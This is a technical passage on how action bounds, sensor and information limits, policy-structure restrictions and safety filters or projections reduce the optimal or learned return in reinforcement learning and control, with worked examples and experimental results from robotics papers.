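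But the result reversed when rewards were rare. In one set of tasks, the policy received at most 1 per step, only when it was performing well, and every step carried a penalty of 0.5 times the squared action averaged over its joints. A policy limited to actions of −1 and 1 loses exactly 0.5 on every step, so its return cannot exceed 500 in a 1,000-step episode. The Gaussian policy could in principle achieve a higher return by using smaller actions, but it learned to reduce the penalty before it had found any reward, and its return converged to 0. The restricted policy could not reduce the penalty, so it kept moving and solved the tasks. The restriction lowered the maximum possible return but raised the return the policy achieved.

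To get both advantages, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Q-Networks*, trained policies that began with two levels per joint and grew to nine, on tasks with quadratic action costs. These policies had a higher final return than policies fixed at two levels and explored better than policies fixed at nine. Raising the action cost made their movements noticeably smoother, with only a minor loss on the original task. Smoothness matters for real machines because abrupt switching wastes energy and wears out parts, and the standard benchmark rewards don't count either effect.

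They also found that two levels work badly when the action sets a robot arm's velocity rather than its acceleration. A mass smooths out abrupt changes in acceleration, so its position still changes gradually, but abrupt changes in velocity affect position much more directly. So whether restricting actions to extremes excludes the best policy depends partly on which quantity the designer lets the policy control.

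### Experiments that vary the bound

Few experimenters have plotted return against the size of an action bound, and those who vary the bound often change something else as well.

*Beyond Distributions* (Lin, 2025) reports one of the largest effects. Its policies choose the direction of the vector of joint commands, while the designer fixes the vector's length, r. On HalfCheetah, a running task with six joints, the mean return over five runs was 7,272 at r = 1.5, 12,750 at r = 2.5 and 12,229 at r = 3.5. Reducing r from 2.5 to 1.5 therefore reduced the return by 43%, while increasing it to 3.5 made little difference. Because r is a fixed length and not a maximum, a policy with r = 2.5 cannot choose a gentler action when it needs one. The results therefore resemble those expected from an upper limit that binds only when it is tight, but they don't test such a limit. On Ant, a four-legged robot,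 Lin found that r = 1.0 worked better than the default of 2.5.

*NFQ2.0* (2025) describes a test on a real cart-pole. The original policy could set the cart's target speed to −300, 0 or 300 in the motor's units, and took 71.4 steps on average to swing the pole up and keep it there. Given 33 speeds between −500 and 500 and no further training, the same network took 64.2 steps, and its average error while balancing fell from 1.24 to 0.76 degrees. The faster swing-up probably comes from the higher speeds and the steadier balance from the finer ones, but the experiment changed both at once. The gain of 7.2 steps is smaller than the original policy's spread of 10.3.

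The same limit can bind in one task and not in another. *FreeSpeed* (2026) studies robot arms that must perform learned movements faster than in their training demonstrations. In simulation, the arm's controller clips commands to the range −1 to 1. This hardly affected the movements at normal speed, but at double speed 59.7% of the commands exceeded the limit. Clipping each component separately can also change the direction of a movement, so the arm may go the wrong way as well as too slowly. When the experimenters widened the limit to 4, no command exceeded it.

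Sometimes a designer can calculate in advance whether a bound is too tight. In *ImpedanceMimic* (2026), a policy moves a joint by shifting the target of a spring-like controller, so the largest torque it can command at the reference pose is the stiffness times the largest permitted shift. With a stiffness of 50 newton-metres per radian and a maximum shift of 0.5 radians, the limit is 25 newton-metres. If the task needs 30, even a fully trained policy can supply the rest only by letting the joint drift away from the pose it is supposed to hold.

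Wider bounds do not always raise a learner's return. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2026), SAC learns badly on legged robots if the bounds are too narrow, because the joints barely move. It also learns badly if they are far too wide, because it spreads its early actions over the whole permitted range and the robot thrashes about from the first step. *MACS* (2025), which trains agents to move atoms into stable crystal structures, compared maximum displacements of 0.1 and 0.2. Training was more stable with the wider bound, but the agents finished in fewer steps with the narrower one. Since a wider bound cannot worsen the optimum, the longer episodes with the wider bound must be due to how the agents learned.

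### Loosening the limit

Loosening a limit slightly and checking whether the optimum changes shows whether the limit binds. In the scalar example, starting from x = 3, raising the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers the best cost by 0.064. The Lagrange multiplier is the rate of improvement at the original limit, 6.47 per unit. Starting from x = 1.5, the cost stays at 3.64 and the multiplier is zero.

In constrained LQR problems, relaxing a limit slightly is enough to show whether it binds. The lowest cost is convex in the limit, so if a small relaxation doesn't reduce it, a larger one won't either. Likewise, if a small increase in a CMDP's budget doesn't improve the best return, a larger one won't. Other problems can have thresholds. A robot that needs 20% more torque to jump a gap gains nothing from 1% more, so an engineer should try a large increase as well as a small one.

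The engineer can observe only the return that a learned policy achieves, and changing the limit may affect learning as well as the optimum. Starting from the existing policy, as in the cart-pole experiment, avoids some of the effect on learning because that policy can already perform the task. The engineer should also keep the early exploration and the reward the same in physical units. Algorithms such as SAC otherwise explore more widely when the limit rises. Many designers penalise the squared ratio of the action to its limit, so doubling the limit cuts the penalty for the same torque to a quarter and changes the task.

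Testing whether a limit binds requires several training runs at each value of the limit. If the return rises reliably when the limit is loosened, the tighter limit was reducing it. If it does not, the limit may not bind at the optimum, or the learner may still be too far from its optimum for the limit to matter. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (2026) describes a suitable range of limits for a rehabilitation robot, at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times the original values, but with only one training run at each, so the effect of the limit cannot be separated from luck.

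## Whether restricted information or policy structure excludes the best policy

Unlike limits on actions and states, some restrictions leave every action available but limit how the agent can choose among them. A robot may have no camera, a policy may have no memory, or a designer may require the policy to be a formula simple enough for an engineer to check. These restrictions lower the best return only if the best policy needs the missing information, memory or complexity.

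### The value of a sensor

Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states, and an agent earns 1 if its action matches the state and 0 otherwise. An agent that can see the state earns 1. An agent whose sensor is correct with probability q ≥ 1/2 does best to follow the sensor, and earns q on average. With q = 0.8, imperfect sensing lowers the best average return from 1 to 0.8.

A better sensor never lowers the best return in this task, and a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell extends this result to every task with a single decision-maker. An agent whose sensor is right 90% of the time can simulate a sensor that is right 80% of the time by reversing each reading with probability 1/8, since 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8. It can then follow any policy designed for the worse sensor and get the same expected return. The policies available with the worse sensor are in effect a subset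 of those available with the better one, so the inequality from the first section applies.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) called one source of data more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision maker using the first can achieve every combination of expected losses achievable with the second. This is always true if adding noise to the first source's readings can reproduce the statistical behavior of the second's. The paper also proved the converse for problems with two states, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) proved the equivalence without requiring a finite number of possible readings. The ranking is only a partial order, as *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. For example, a camera and a microphone each help in tasks where the other is useless, so neither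 is more informative.

### When hiding information costs nothing

A sensor that shows an agent which of two states it is in cannot increase its return if the same action is best in both. Suppose action A earns 1 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, while action B earns 0 and 0.5. The agent should choose A whatever it sees, so a designer can hide the state without reducing the agent's return. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) gives a similar general condition, that a summary of the available information loses nothing if the agent always chooses the same action from the summary as it would from the full information.

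A sensor can also be too inaccurate to increase return. Suppose the first state has probability 0.8 and the agent again earns 1 for matching the state. Always guessing the first state earns 0.8 on average. If the sensor is right 70% of the time, a reading that points to the second state raises its probability from 0.2 to only 0.37, so the agent should still guess the first. The sensor doesn't increase return until its accuracy exceeds 80%.

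Blackwell's theorem assumes that the agent makes the best use of its information. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) warns that more informative data can hurt an agent that follows some other rule. If the agent in the last example always trusts its 70% sensor, it earns 0.7, less than it would earn with no sensor. Removing an input can therefore raise the return of a trained policy that was misusing it, though not the optimal return.

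### Upper bounds on return for a given sensor

For most robots nobody can compute the best return with a given sensor, but it is sometimes possible to prove that no policy can exceed a certain level. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, derive such a bound from two quantities. One is b, the best return of a policy that ignores the sensor, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The other is I, the mutual information between the sensor reading and the state, which measures how much the reading reduces uncertainty about the state. For a single decision, no policy can have an expected return above the largest p that satisfies

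p ln(p/b) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − b)) ≤ I

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that lands heads with probability b. It grows as p rises above b, so a task in which blind policies do badly needs a more informative sensor to reach the same return. In the two-state example, b is 0.5 and I is ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q). The left side has the same form with p in place of q, so the bound is exactly q, which is the optimum. In general, the bound may be higher than the optimum.

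Majumdar and colleagues tested the bound on a simulated robot that must get past six randomly placed obstacles. The robot reads a depth sensor once, chooses one of ten paths, and earns 1 if it avoids a collision. With a sensor that measures distance along 5 rays, the upper bound on any policy's average return is 0.79, at 95% confidence. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor earned about 0.86. Using 5 rays instead of 50 therefore lowers the best achievable return by at least about 0.07, whatever the policy's size or design.

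This method is one of the few that can measure the gap between two optima without computing either. It subtracts an upper bound on the best restricted policy's return from a lower bound on the best unrestricted policy's return, which gives a guaranteed minimum for the gap. Comparing two trained policies gives no such guarantee. The method cannot show that a restriction leaves the best achievable return unchanged, and it requires a finite set of actions and a mathematical model of the sensor. Extending it to many steps means working backwards from the last step over all possible action sequences, which is practical only for short tasks.

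Majumdar and colleagues also give an example in which a blind robot does well. Five squares lie in a row, with the goal in the middle and lava at the right-hand end. The robot starts on a random square other than the lava. In each of five steps, it earns 1 at the goal, 0.1 on any other safe square and nothing in the lava. Moving left, then right twice, brings it to the goal from every starting square, because it stays at the goal once it arrives and cannot move further left from the left-hand end. This sequence earns 3.425 on average. A robot that can see its position would go straight to the goal and earn 4.1 on average, so blindness reduces the best return by about 16%.

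### The data-rate theorem

In an unstable system, too little information can make every policy fail. Suppose the distance x from a target grows by a factor of a at each step unless the controller corrects it, so that x′ = ax + u + w, where u is the action and w is a disturbance. If the controller can locate x only to within an interval, that interval becomes a times as wide after one step. A message of R bits can narrow it by a factor of at most 2^R, so the controller's uncertainty shrinks only if 2^R > a, or R > log₂ a.

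With a = 3, one bit per step multiplies the interval by 1.5, while two bits multiply it by 0.75. The data-rate theorem gives the threshold between growth and shrinkage. Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues (2009) explain in *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* that below this threshold, no scheme for encoding measurements and choosing actions can stabilise the system. If the agent is penalised for its squared distance from the target, the average penalty in an unlimited run then grows without bound, so the optimum gap is infinite.

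*Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives the threshold for a system with several dimensions as the sum of the logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues, the factors by which the system's unstable parts grow. Growth factors of 3, 1.5 and 0.5 require log₂ 3 + log₂ 1.5, or about 2.2 bits per step, because the part with a factor of 0.5 shrinks on its own. Minero and colleagues also consider wireless links whose capacity varies at random. If each message either delivers a perfect measurement or is lost, the average squared error stays bounded only when the probability of loss is below 1/a². For a growth factor a of 1.5, the link can lose up to 44% of its messages.

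A data rate above the threshold makes stability possible, but the limited information can still make control less accurate. In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove that a controller receiving one of M possible messages at each step can stabilize the system only if M is at least the whole-number part of a, plus one. A single bit is therefore enough when a is at least 1 and below 2. If disturbances never exceed B in size, a one-bit controller can keep the position within B/(1 − a/2) of the target in the long run, which is 4B for a = 1.5 and 20B for a = 1.9. A controller that sees the exact position can stay within B by cancelling everything except the latest disturbance.

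Memory matters more than the number of bits. If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, a quantiser that always divides the line into the same intervals cannot keep the cost bounded, however many bits it sends, because a large disturbance will eventually carry the position far beyond the outermost interval. Kostina and colleagues' controller succeeds with one bit because the bit's meaning changes over time. The bit usually indicates which side of the target the system is on, but at regular intervals it indicates whether the position is still within the expected range. If it is not, the controller searches over ever larger ranges until it finds the system again.

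### Policies trained with fewer bits

A learned policy may need very little of what its sensors record. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) gives the example of a car that keeps to its lane. Its camera supplies millions of bits, but steering requires only a few bits about the car's position in the lane. The paper's method, RPC, limits the average number of bits a policy uses per observation. One network compresses each observation into a summary, and another predicts the next summary from the current summary and action. Only information that the second network failed to predict counts toward the limit, so training favors policies that reach predictable situations as well as ignore detail.

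On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, RPC achieved a return of 3,562 with 0.3 bits per observation. A recurrent network with a standard information limit achieved 1,978 at the same rate, and two simpler methods achieved about 530. Return varied widely between compression methods, but all four policies were compressed, so the comparison doesn't measure how much return the limit removed.

A test with missing observations gives a better indication. Eysenbach and colleagues compared RPC with ordinary uncompressed policies, adding models to the latter to fill in missing data. When no observations were missing, all the methods performed similarly, even though RPC used only 0.1 bits per observation on HalfCheetah and 3 bits on Walker. On at least one task, therefore, RPC kept most of the return under a severe limit on information.

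Eysenbach and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that policies using few bits often earn less on the tasks they train on. Their driving experiments suggest why. The simulated car earned reward for travelling fast without hitting other vehicles, and overtaking requires precise information about where those vehicles are. More compressed policies overtook fewer cars and left larger gaps. However, when the researchers made an ant-like robot heavier or its floor more slippery after training, compressed policies did better than an uncompressed one. This doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the uncompressed policy had learned to do well in the original environment, not the changed one.

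They also prove that an RPC policy loses at most R_max√(C/2) if it stops observing, where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the information it uses over a whole discounted episode. This bound is useful only when C is very small. At 0.1 bits per observation with γ = 0.99, C is about 10 bits, and the bound is larger than R_max.

*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments that penalised policies for making their actions depend on the state. In both test environments, the more a penalty reduced this dependence, the less return the policy earned. Heavily penalised policies mostly chose whatever action was common overall.

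Which information a designer removes matters as well as how much. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023) reports that four-legged robots trotted and bounded much less well without certain key measurements. But when the robot had to get up from lying on its back, a selected policy that used only five of the less important measurements did about as well as one that used all the measurements, although far fewer training runs succeeded. Removing the other measurements here made a good policy harder to learn but did not exclude one.

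### Games

Blackwell's theorem can fail when other decision-makers respond to what an agent knows. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) describes a game in which two players guess whether a card is red or black. The second player hears the first player's guess before choosing. If they guess the same colour, each gets $2. Otherwise, the player who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing.

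When neither player can see the card, the second does best by guessing the opposite colour from the first, and each expects $3. If both can see it, they both name the true colour and get only $2 each. Neither can do better by ignoring the card, because a player who names the wrong colour while the other names the right one gets nothing.

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it if the other player's information stays the same. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel extend this result from finite games to a broad class of games with continuous measurements and actions.

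Having fewer options can help too. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. If one goes and the other yields, the one who goes gets 3 and the one who yields gets 1. If both yield, each gets 2, and if both go, each gets 0. When neither can predict the other, one equilibrium has each driver going with probability one half and expecting 1.5. A driver who visibly cannot stop will get 3, because the other driver's best response is to yield. The subset inequality does not apply because the other driver responds to the restriction.

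### Deterministic and memoryless policies

Restrictions on the form of a policy can be free as well. As the first section noted, a finite discounted MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Randomising cannot improve on it, because a random mixture of actions has an average value, which is never above that of the best action. Memory doesn't help either, because of the Markov assumption. (If episodes have a fixed length, the state must include the time remaining.)

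A cost budget changes this, as the two-route example showed, and so does partial observation. Suppose a corridor has three squares with the goal in the middle. A robot starts at the left or right end with equal probability, and the two ends look identical. It earns 1 for reaching the goal, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier step, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The best returns are:

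| Policy | Best expected return |
|---|---|
| Sees which end it is at | 1.000 |
| Cannot tell the ends apart, but has a memory | 0.950 |
| No memory, may choose at random | 0.909 |
| No memory, deterministic | 0.500 |

The robot with a memory tries one direction, then the other if the first fails. A robot without memory can toss a coin to choose its direction at each step, and will eventually reach the goal. The deterministic memoryless robot always moves in the same direction, so in half of cases it pushes against a wall forever. The poor sensor alone lowers the return by only 0.05. Banning memory lowers it by another 0.041, and banning randomness as well lowers it by a further 0.409.

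*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) measures the effect of partial observation in a problem with a cost constraint. The best policy with full observation earned a return of 4.162 at a cost of 0.692. With partial observation, a policy computed by an approximate solver earned 3.426 at a cost of 0.684. This return is about 18% lower, though some of the difference may come from the approximation. In a separate experiment, a learner chose its actions from a short history of observations, and lengthening that history brought its performance closer to that of a learner with full observation. Unconstrained versions of this learner did not always earn more than constrained ones, because neither had reached its optimum.

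### Structures that cover every stabilising controller

Some designers require a policy to keep the system stable, so that a bounded disturbance cannot cause an unbounded response. This requirement need not exclude the best policy, since instability usually drives the return towards minus infinity. It is difficult, however, to find a family of policies that contains every stabilising policy and no others.

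The Youla parameterisation has given control engineers such a family for linear systems since the 1970s. In its simplest version, which applies to a system that is already stable, the controller runs a model of the system alongside the real one and subtracts the model's predicted output from the measured output. If the model is exact, this removes the effect of the controller's own actions, so the difference depends only on disturbances. The controller then passes this difference through any stable filter, Q, to choose its next action.

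Every such controller keeps the system stable, since bounded disturbances produce bounded actions, which a stable system turns into bounded outputs. Conversely, any stabilising controller makes the action depend stably on past disturbances. Using that dependence as Q reproduces the controller, so the family contains every stabilising controller.

For example, let x′ = 0.5x + u + w, with disturbance w and controller u = −Kx. Starting from x = 0, the controller's action equals −K times the latest disturbance, plus −K(0.5 − K) times the one before, plus −K(0.5 − K)² times the one before that, and so on. These weights shrink towards zero exactly when K is between −0.5 and 1.5, which is also when the controller stabilises the system. With K = 0.4, the weights are −0.4, −0.04, −0.004 and so on, so a filter that uses only the last two disturbances approximates the controller very closely.

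The parameterisation can also make learning easier. States and actions depend linearly on the weights in Q, so a quadratic cost is convex in those weights and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. Newer versions extend the approach to nonlinear policies by using a neural network for Q that is stable whatever its weights are, so the learner can adjust them without risking an unstable controller.

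The argument depends on the model being accurate. If it is inaccurate, the remainder also contains effects of the controller's own actions, and a strong response to it can destabilise the system. The designer must then limit how strongly Q responds, which may exclude the best policy. Some other stability requirements are too strict even with a perfect model. For example, a rule that the distance to the target must fall at every step would prevent a car from parallel parking, because the car first has to drive past the space.

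### Witsenhausen's counterexample

The best unconstrained controller in the previous section was linear. With normally distributed noise, it remains linear even if it receives only noisy measurements, provided that it stores them. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen showed that the best controller can be nonlinear in a problem with only two decisions if the second decision-maker doesn't know what the first one saw.

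A position x₀ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first controller measures x₀ exactly and can shift it by any amount u. The second controller measures the new position with added noise of standard deviation 1 and estimates the new position from that measurement. The total penalty is 0.04u² for the shift plus the squared error of the estimate.

If both controllers must use linear rules, the lowest expected cost is 0.96. Under a simple nonlinear rule, the first controller moves the position to 4 if it is positive and to −4 if it is negative, at an expected cost of about 0.363. The second controller then only has to determine which of the two positions it is. Its reading has the wrong sign about 3 times in 100,000, which adds about 0.002 to the expected cost. The total is about 0.37, so requiring linear rules makes the lowest expected cost at least 2.6 times as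 high.

The nonlinear rule works because the first controller uses the position to send a message that noise can hardly corrupt. If the second controller knew x₀, it wouldn't need the message. The first could leave the position alone, the second could report it exactly, and linear rules would achieve zero cost. Linear rules therefore do worse only because information is also restricted. A single agent without memory can face the same problem, since it cannot use earlier observations in later decisions. Restricting both the memory and the form of a policy may reduce performance much more than the effect of either restriction alone would suggest.

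### Simple policies in experiments

Very simple policies have sometimes matched deep networks on standard robot benchmarks. In 2018, Mania, Guy and Recht trained policies that compute each action as a linear function of the robot's normalised state. Their algorithm perturbed the weights at random and moved them in the directions that increased return. On the MuJoCo walking and running tasks, it needed about as much experience as the best deep methods of the time, and at least 15 times less computation than the fastest of them.

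These results show that linear policies could match the returns of deep networks at the time. As with the policies limited to extreme actions, matching a trained network doesn't show that the restriction leaves the optimum unchanged. Returns also varied a lot between random seeds, which makes it hard to tell whether two kinds of policy perform equally well.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested an even tighter restriction by using policies without sensors. Simple oscillators move the joints in a repeating pattern, and an engineer can tell what each of the few parameters does. These policies performed respectably in five simulated locomotion tasks. Because they did not use sensors, they unsurprisingly lost less performance than deep policies when sensors became noisy or failed. The oscillators also transferred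 from simulation to a real four-legged robot with elastic joints, whereas policies trained with reinforcement learning did not transfer without randomised training or a redesigned reward.

A blind policy's respectable return may not be optimal, and walking on even ground suits such a policy unusually well because the same movement works at every step. Feedback is more valuable when something disturbs the robot. In the 2023 tests of sensory feedback, policies that reacted to their sensors outperformed recordings of their own movements played back without feedback. A designer who wants a simple policy for a real robot should therefore compare it with a more complex one under the disturbances the robot is likely to meet.

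## How much return is lost by the method of enforcement

The mechanism that enforces a safety limit can reduce return beyond any loss caused by the limit itself. A filter may block safe actions, correct a policy that was not trained to account for corrections, or deprive the learner of information about how to improve. A penalty may make the policy more cautious than the limit requires. In an experiment, all of these losses look like a necessary result of safety, although a better mechanism could recover them without loosening the limit.

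### Safe sets that are too small

A filter whose safe set is smaller than necessary also blocks safe behaviour. The cart in the section on limits on actions and states could travel 1 metre from rest to rest in 2 seconds. Suppose it must not pass the end point, and an engineer who is unsure of the brakes builds a filter that assumes they have half their actual strength. The cart then has to start braking a third of the way along, and the trip takes 2.45 seconds. The position limit alone would not slow the trip, so the filter causes the whole 22% delay.

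A common type of filter, the control barrier function, adds caution in another way. It uses a number h that is positive in safe states, and limits how fast h may fall. For example, h might be a robot's distance to a wall, and the filter might let it fall by at most a fifth of its current value per step. A robot 1 metre away would then need at least 11 steps to get within 10 centimetres of the wall, however quickly it could stop.

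When the designer doesn't know the dynamics, the safe set can start small and grow. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train several networks on recorded data to predict a robot's movements, and treat the predictions as unreliable where the networks disagree. They then use this learned model to train a filter that blocks unsafe actions. The filter gets a reward of 1 for each step spent in states that are both safe and predictable, a large penalty for leaving them, and a smaller penalty that discourages it from blocking more actions than necessary. As the filtered robot collects data, the predictions become reliable over a wider area and the next filter permits more. On a cart-pole task and a simulated walker, the method performed at least as well as established safe methods, with at least a hundred times fewer failures during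 training. Some of the return that such a robot loses early on is therefore lost because its model lacks data, and collecting more can recover it under the same constraint.

### Filters added after training

The simplest way to use a filter is to train without it and switch it on at deployment. Let π be the trained policy. The filter then changes return by the average advantage, relative to π, of the filtered agent's actions, divided by 1 − γ, by the performance difference lemma from the first section. If π is deterministic, its own actions have zero advantage, so only corrected steps contribute to the change. With γ = 0.99, a filter that replaces the action on 5% of steps with one of advantage −0.2 lowers return by 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1. Correcting half of all steps, with the same advantage, lowers it by 10.

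A policy trained without the filter may well trigger it often. If the policy outputs an action that would drive a car into a wall and the filter stops the car, the car is in nearly the same state on the next step, so the policy outputs the same action again. Training with the filter recovered most of a similar loss in return for the drone in the section on how constraints can help.

How much return such a policy loses also depends on how the filter chooses its corrections. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* compares three filters in a simulated car park with four bays. The policy combines four controllers, each trained for one bay, and gives more weight to bays that are close and straight ahead. In one layout, a wall blocks the bays it initially weights most heavily. All three filters planned 20 steps (two seconds) ahead under the same constraints, and none allowed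 a collision in 50 trials.

- The first corrects only the manoeuvre with the most weight. It never reached a bay, and its average return was 213.
- The second corrects all four manoeuvres separately and picks the one with the best predicted return over the next two seconds. It never reached a bay either, and its return was 271.
- The third looks for a safe path that is likely under the whole mixture of manoeuvres, so it can turn towards the other side. It parked every time, with a return of 366.

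The first filter's design therefore reduced its return by at least 153. Without the wall it had the highest return of the three, 382, but only when it planned 20 steps ahead. With 10 steps it never parked, and its return was 189. The paper also gives a return of 528 for the unfiltered policy, but that was in a car park without obstacles, so it isn't a fair baseline for any of the filters.

### Testing a bound on the loss

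The same paper's bound on the return lost to a filter, given in the first section, is √2 · γ · ε · √δ / (1 − γ)². If γ is 0.99, the largest advantage ε is 1, and the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence δ between the action probabilities with and without the filter is 0.01, the bound is about 1,400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can return more than 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

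Applying the lemma directly gives a much tighter bound. The advantages of π's own actions average zero in every state, so the filter can lower the average only by moving probability from better actions to worse ones. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of δ moves at most √(δ/2) of the probability, which is about 7% here. Each unit moved lowers the average by at most 2ε, so the loss per step is at most √2 · ε · √δ, or 0.14. Dividing by 1 − γ gives a total loss of at most about 14, so the filtered policy would keep at least about 86 of a return of 100.

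Both bounds require δ to be finite. δ is infinite if the original policy chooses randomly from a continuous range of actions and the filter returns a single action, as most filters do. For such a filter, an engineer would learn more from counting the corrections and estimating how much each one reduces return.

### Filters that plan for later corrections

Most filters choose the safe action closest to the proposed one. This keeps each correction as small as possible but can make the total larger, because a command that is safe now may lead to a place where the filter has to intervene hard. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, train a network W to estimate the smallest total correction still needed from each state, where the size of a correction is the squared distance between the two commands. For each candidate action,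 their filter calculates

correction now + W(next state) − W(current state)

If W is accurate, this sum is zero for the best action and positive for the others. The filter penalises actions for which the sum exceeds a set tolerance. The safety condition remains a hard constraint, so errors in W can make the filter inefficient but not unsafe.

They tested it on a simplified quadrotor that had to fly past two spherical obstacles. In one flight, the initial command was safe and the usual filter left it unchanged. The new filter immediately made a correction of 0.72, which lowered the estimated future corrections by 0.70. Over the whole flight, its corrections added up to 93.6, compared with 218.0 for the usual filter and 74.4 for the best solution found offline. The table gives the averages over 100 starting points.

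| Filter | Total correction | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Usual (closest safe action) | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| With learned future corrections | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

Every flight was safe and reached the goal. The experiment measures corrections rather than return and uses a single arrangement of obstacles, so it shows only that the usual filter intervenes about twice as much as it needs to. The comparison also takes the barrier condition as given. If that condition is stricter than safety requires, all three filters intervene more than safety requires.

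A perfect filter never changes a safe action, so it would have let the quadrotor's first command through. The theorem about perfect filters assumes that the policy is trained with the filter and can adapt to it. A fixed policy can't adapt, so a filter added at deployment may do better by correcting some safe actions early.

### Action aliasing

Projection, which means choosing the closest safe action, can also lower return because the closest safe action isn't always the best one. Suppose two motors must together supply a force of 4, and the policy proposes 2 from each. If the first motor may supply only 1, projection gives 1 and 2, which is too little, although 1 and 3 would be safe and sufficient. In *Safe reinforcement learning via projection on a safe set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) asked how a learner can still reach the optimum. One answer, as Autenrieb and colleagues describe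 it, is to choose the safe action with the best learned value instead of the closest one. Another is to train the policy with the projection in place, so that it learns to propose 3 for the second motor.

Such training has its own problem, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. When several unsafe proposed actions lie on the same line perpendicular to the edge of the safe set, projection maps them all to the point where that line meets the edge. They then lead to the same reward and next state, so the learner can't distinguish the ones that are closer to being safe.

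Suppose an action has two parts, a₁ and a₂, and its value is −(a₁ − 0.2)² − (a₂ − 0.8)². The filter caps a₁ at 1. The best action, (0.2, 0.8), is safe, so the constraint does not lower the best achievable return. But if the policy starts by proposing (3, 0.5), the filter executes (1, 0.5). Changing a₂ changes the result, so the learner moves it to 0.8. Changing the proposed a₁ from 3 to 2.9 does not change the executed action, so the learner leaves it at 3. The agent then executes (1, 0.8), and the filter causes the entire loss of 0.64.

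Designers can place the projection in the environment, so that the learner observes only the consequences of its proposals, or in the policy, as a last layer through which the training algorithm calculates gradients. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same either way, provided that the agent starts in a state where some safe action exists and that the safe actions form a convex set, so that each proposal has exactly one closest safe action. The values are equal because both versions go through the same steps, from state to proposal to safe action to next state, and differ only in whether the projection counts as part of the agent or the environment. The theorem compares two filtered problems, so it doesn't imply that filtering leaves the best achievable return unchanged.

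The two versions differ in how they learn. For a policy π with parameters θ that always picks one action per state, the gradient is

∇J = E[∇π(s) · ∇Q(s, a)]

where the first factor is the effect of the parameters on the action and the second is the effect of the action on its value. If the projection is in the environment, an exact estimate of Q is flat in the perpendicular direction, so the second factor loses that component. A neural network's estimate is never exact, and its errors may leave some slope for the learner to follow. If the projection is in the policy, the first factor also includes the derivative of the projection, which is exactly zero in the perpendicular direction. More accurate or less accurate value estimates make no difference to that. At a corner of the safe set, where several limits apply at once, even more directions disappear.

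The two versions make identical updates in algorithms that choose actions at random and learn only state values, such as advantage actor-critic (A2C), but aliasing can still affect both versions.

### Repairing the gradient

The usual remedy is the penalty from the drone experiment, which subtracts w times the squared correction from the reward. In the example above, the penalty is 4w at a₁ = 3 and falls as a₁ approaches 1, so the learner again has a reason to reduce a₁. This works when the projection is part of the environment. When it is part of the policy, a reward penalty can't restore the missing part of the derivative, so designers add a term to the policy's training objective instead. The simpler version of this term penalises the current correction, which can bring proposals only to the edge of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second network that estimates the discounted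 total of future corrections, and in their illustrations this also brings proposals into the interior of the set.

They tested these remedies on four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump. The table shows average returns over seven training runs of TD3, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy. All returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better. The "repaired" columns use the best of the remedies and weights they tried.

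| Task | Environment, no repair | Environment, repaired | Policy, no repair | Policy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

The results in each row are for the same task and the same set of safe actions, so the constraint can't explain the differences within a row. On the obstacle task, repair cut the return lost by projecting inside the policy by nearly half. The repaired columns report the best of several settings, which favours them somewhat, and the standard deviations on that task are around 20. Projecting inside the policy also took 3.6 to 12.5 times as much computing time.

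A2C on the pendulum showed the largest difference, with a return of −177.1 without repair and −7.1 with the best penalty on current corrections. An experimenter who saw only the first figure might conclude that safety had made the task impossible.

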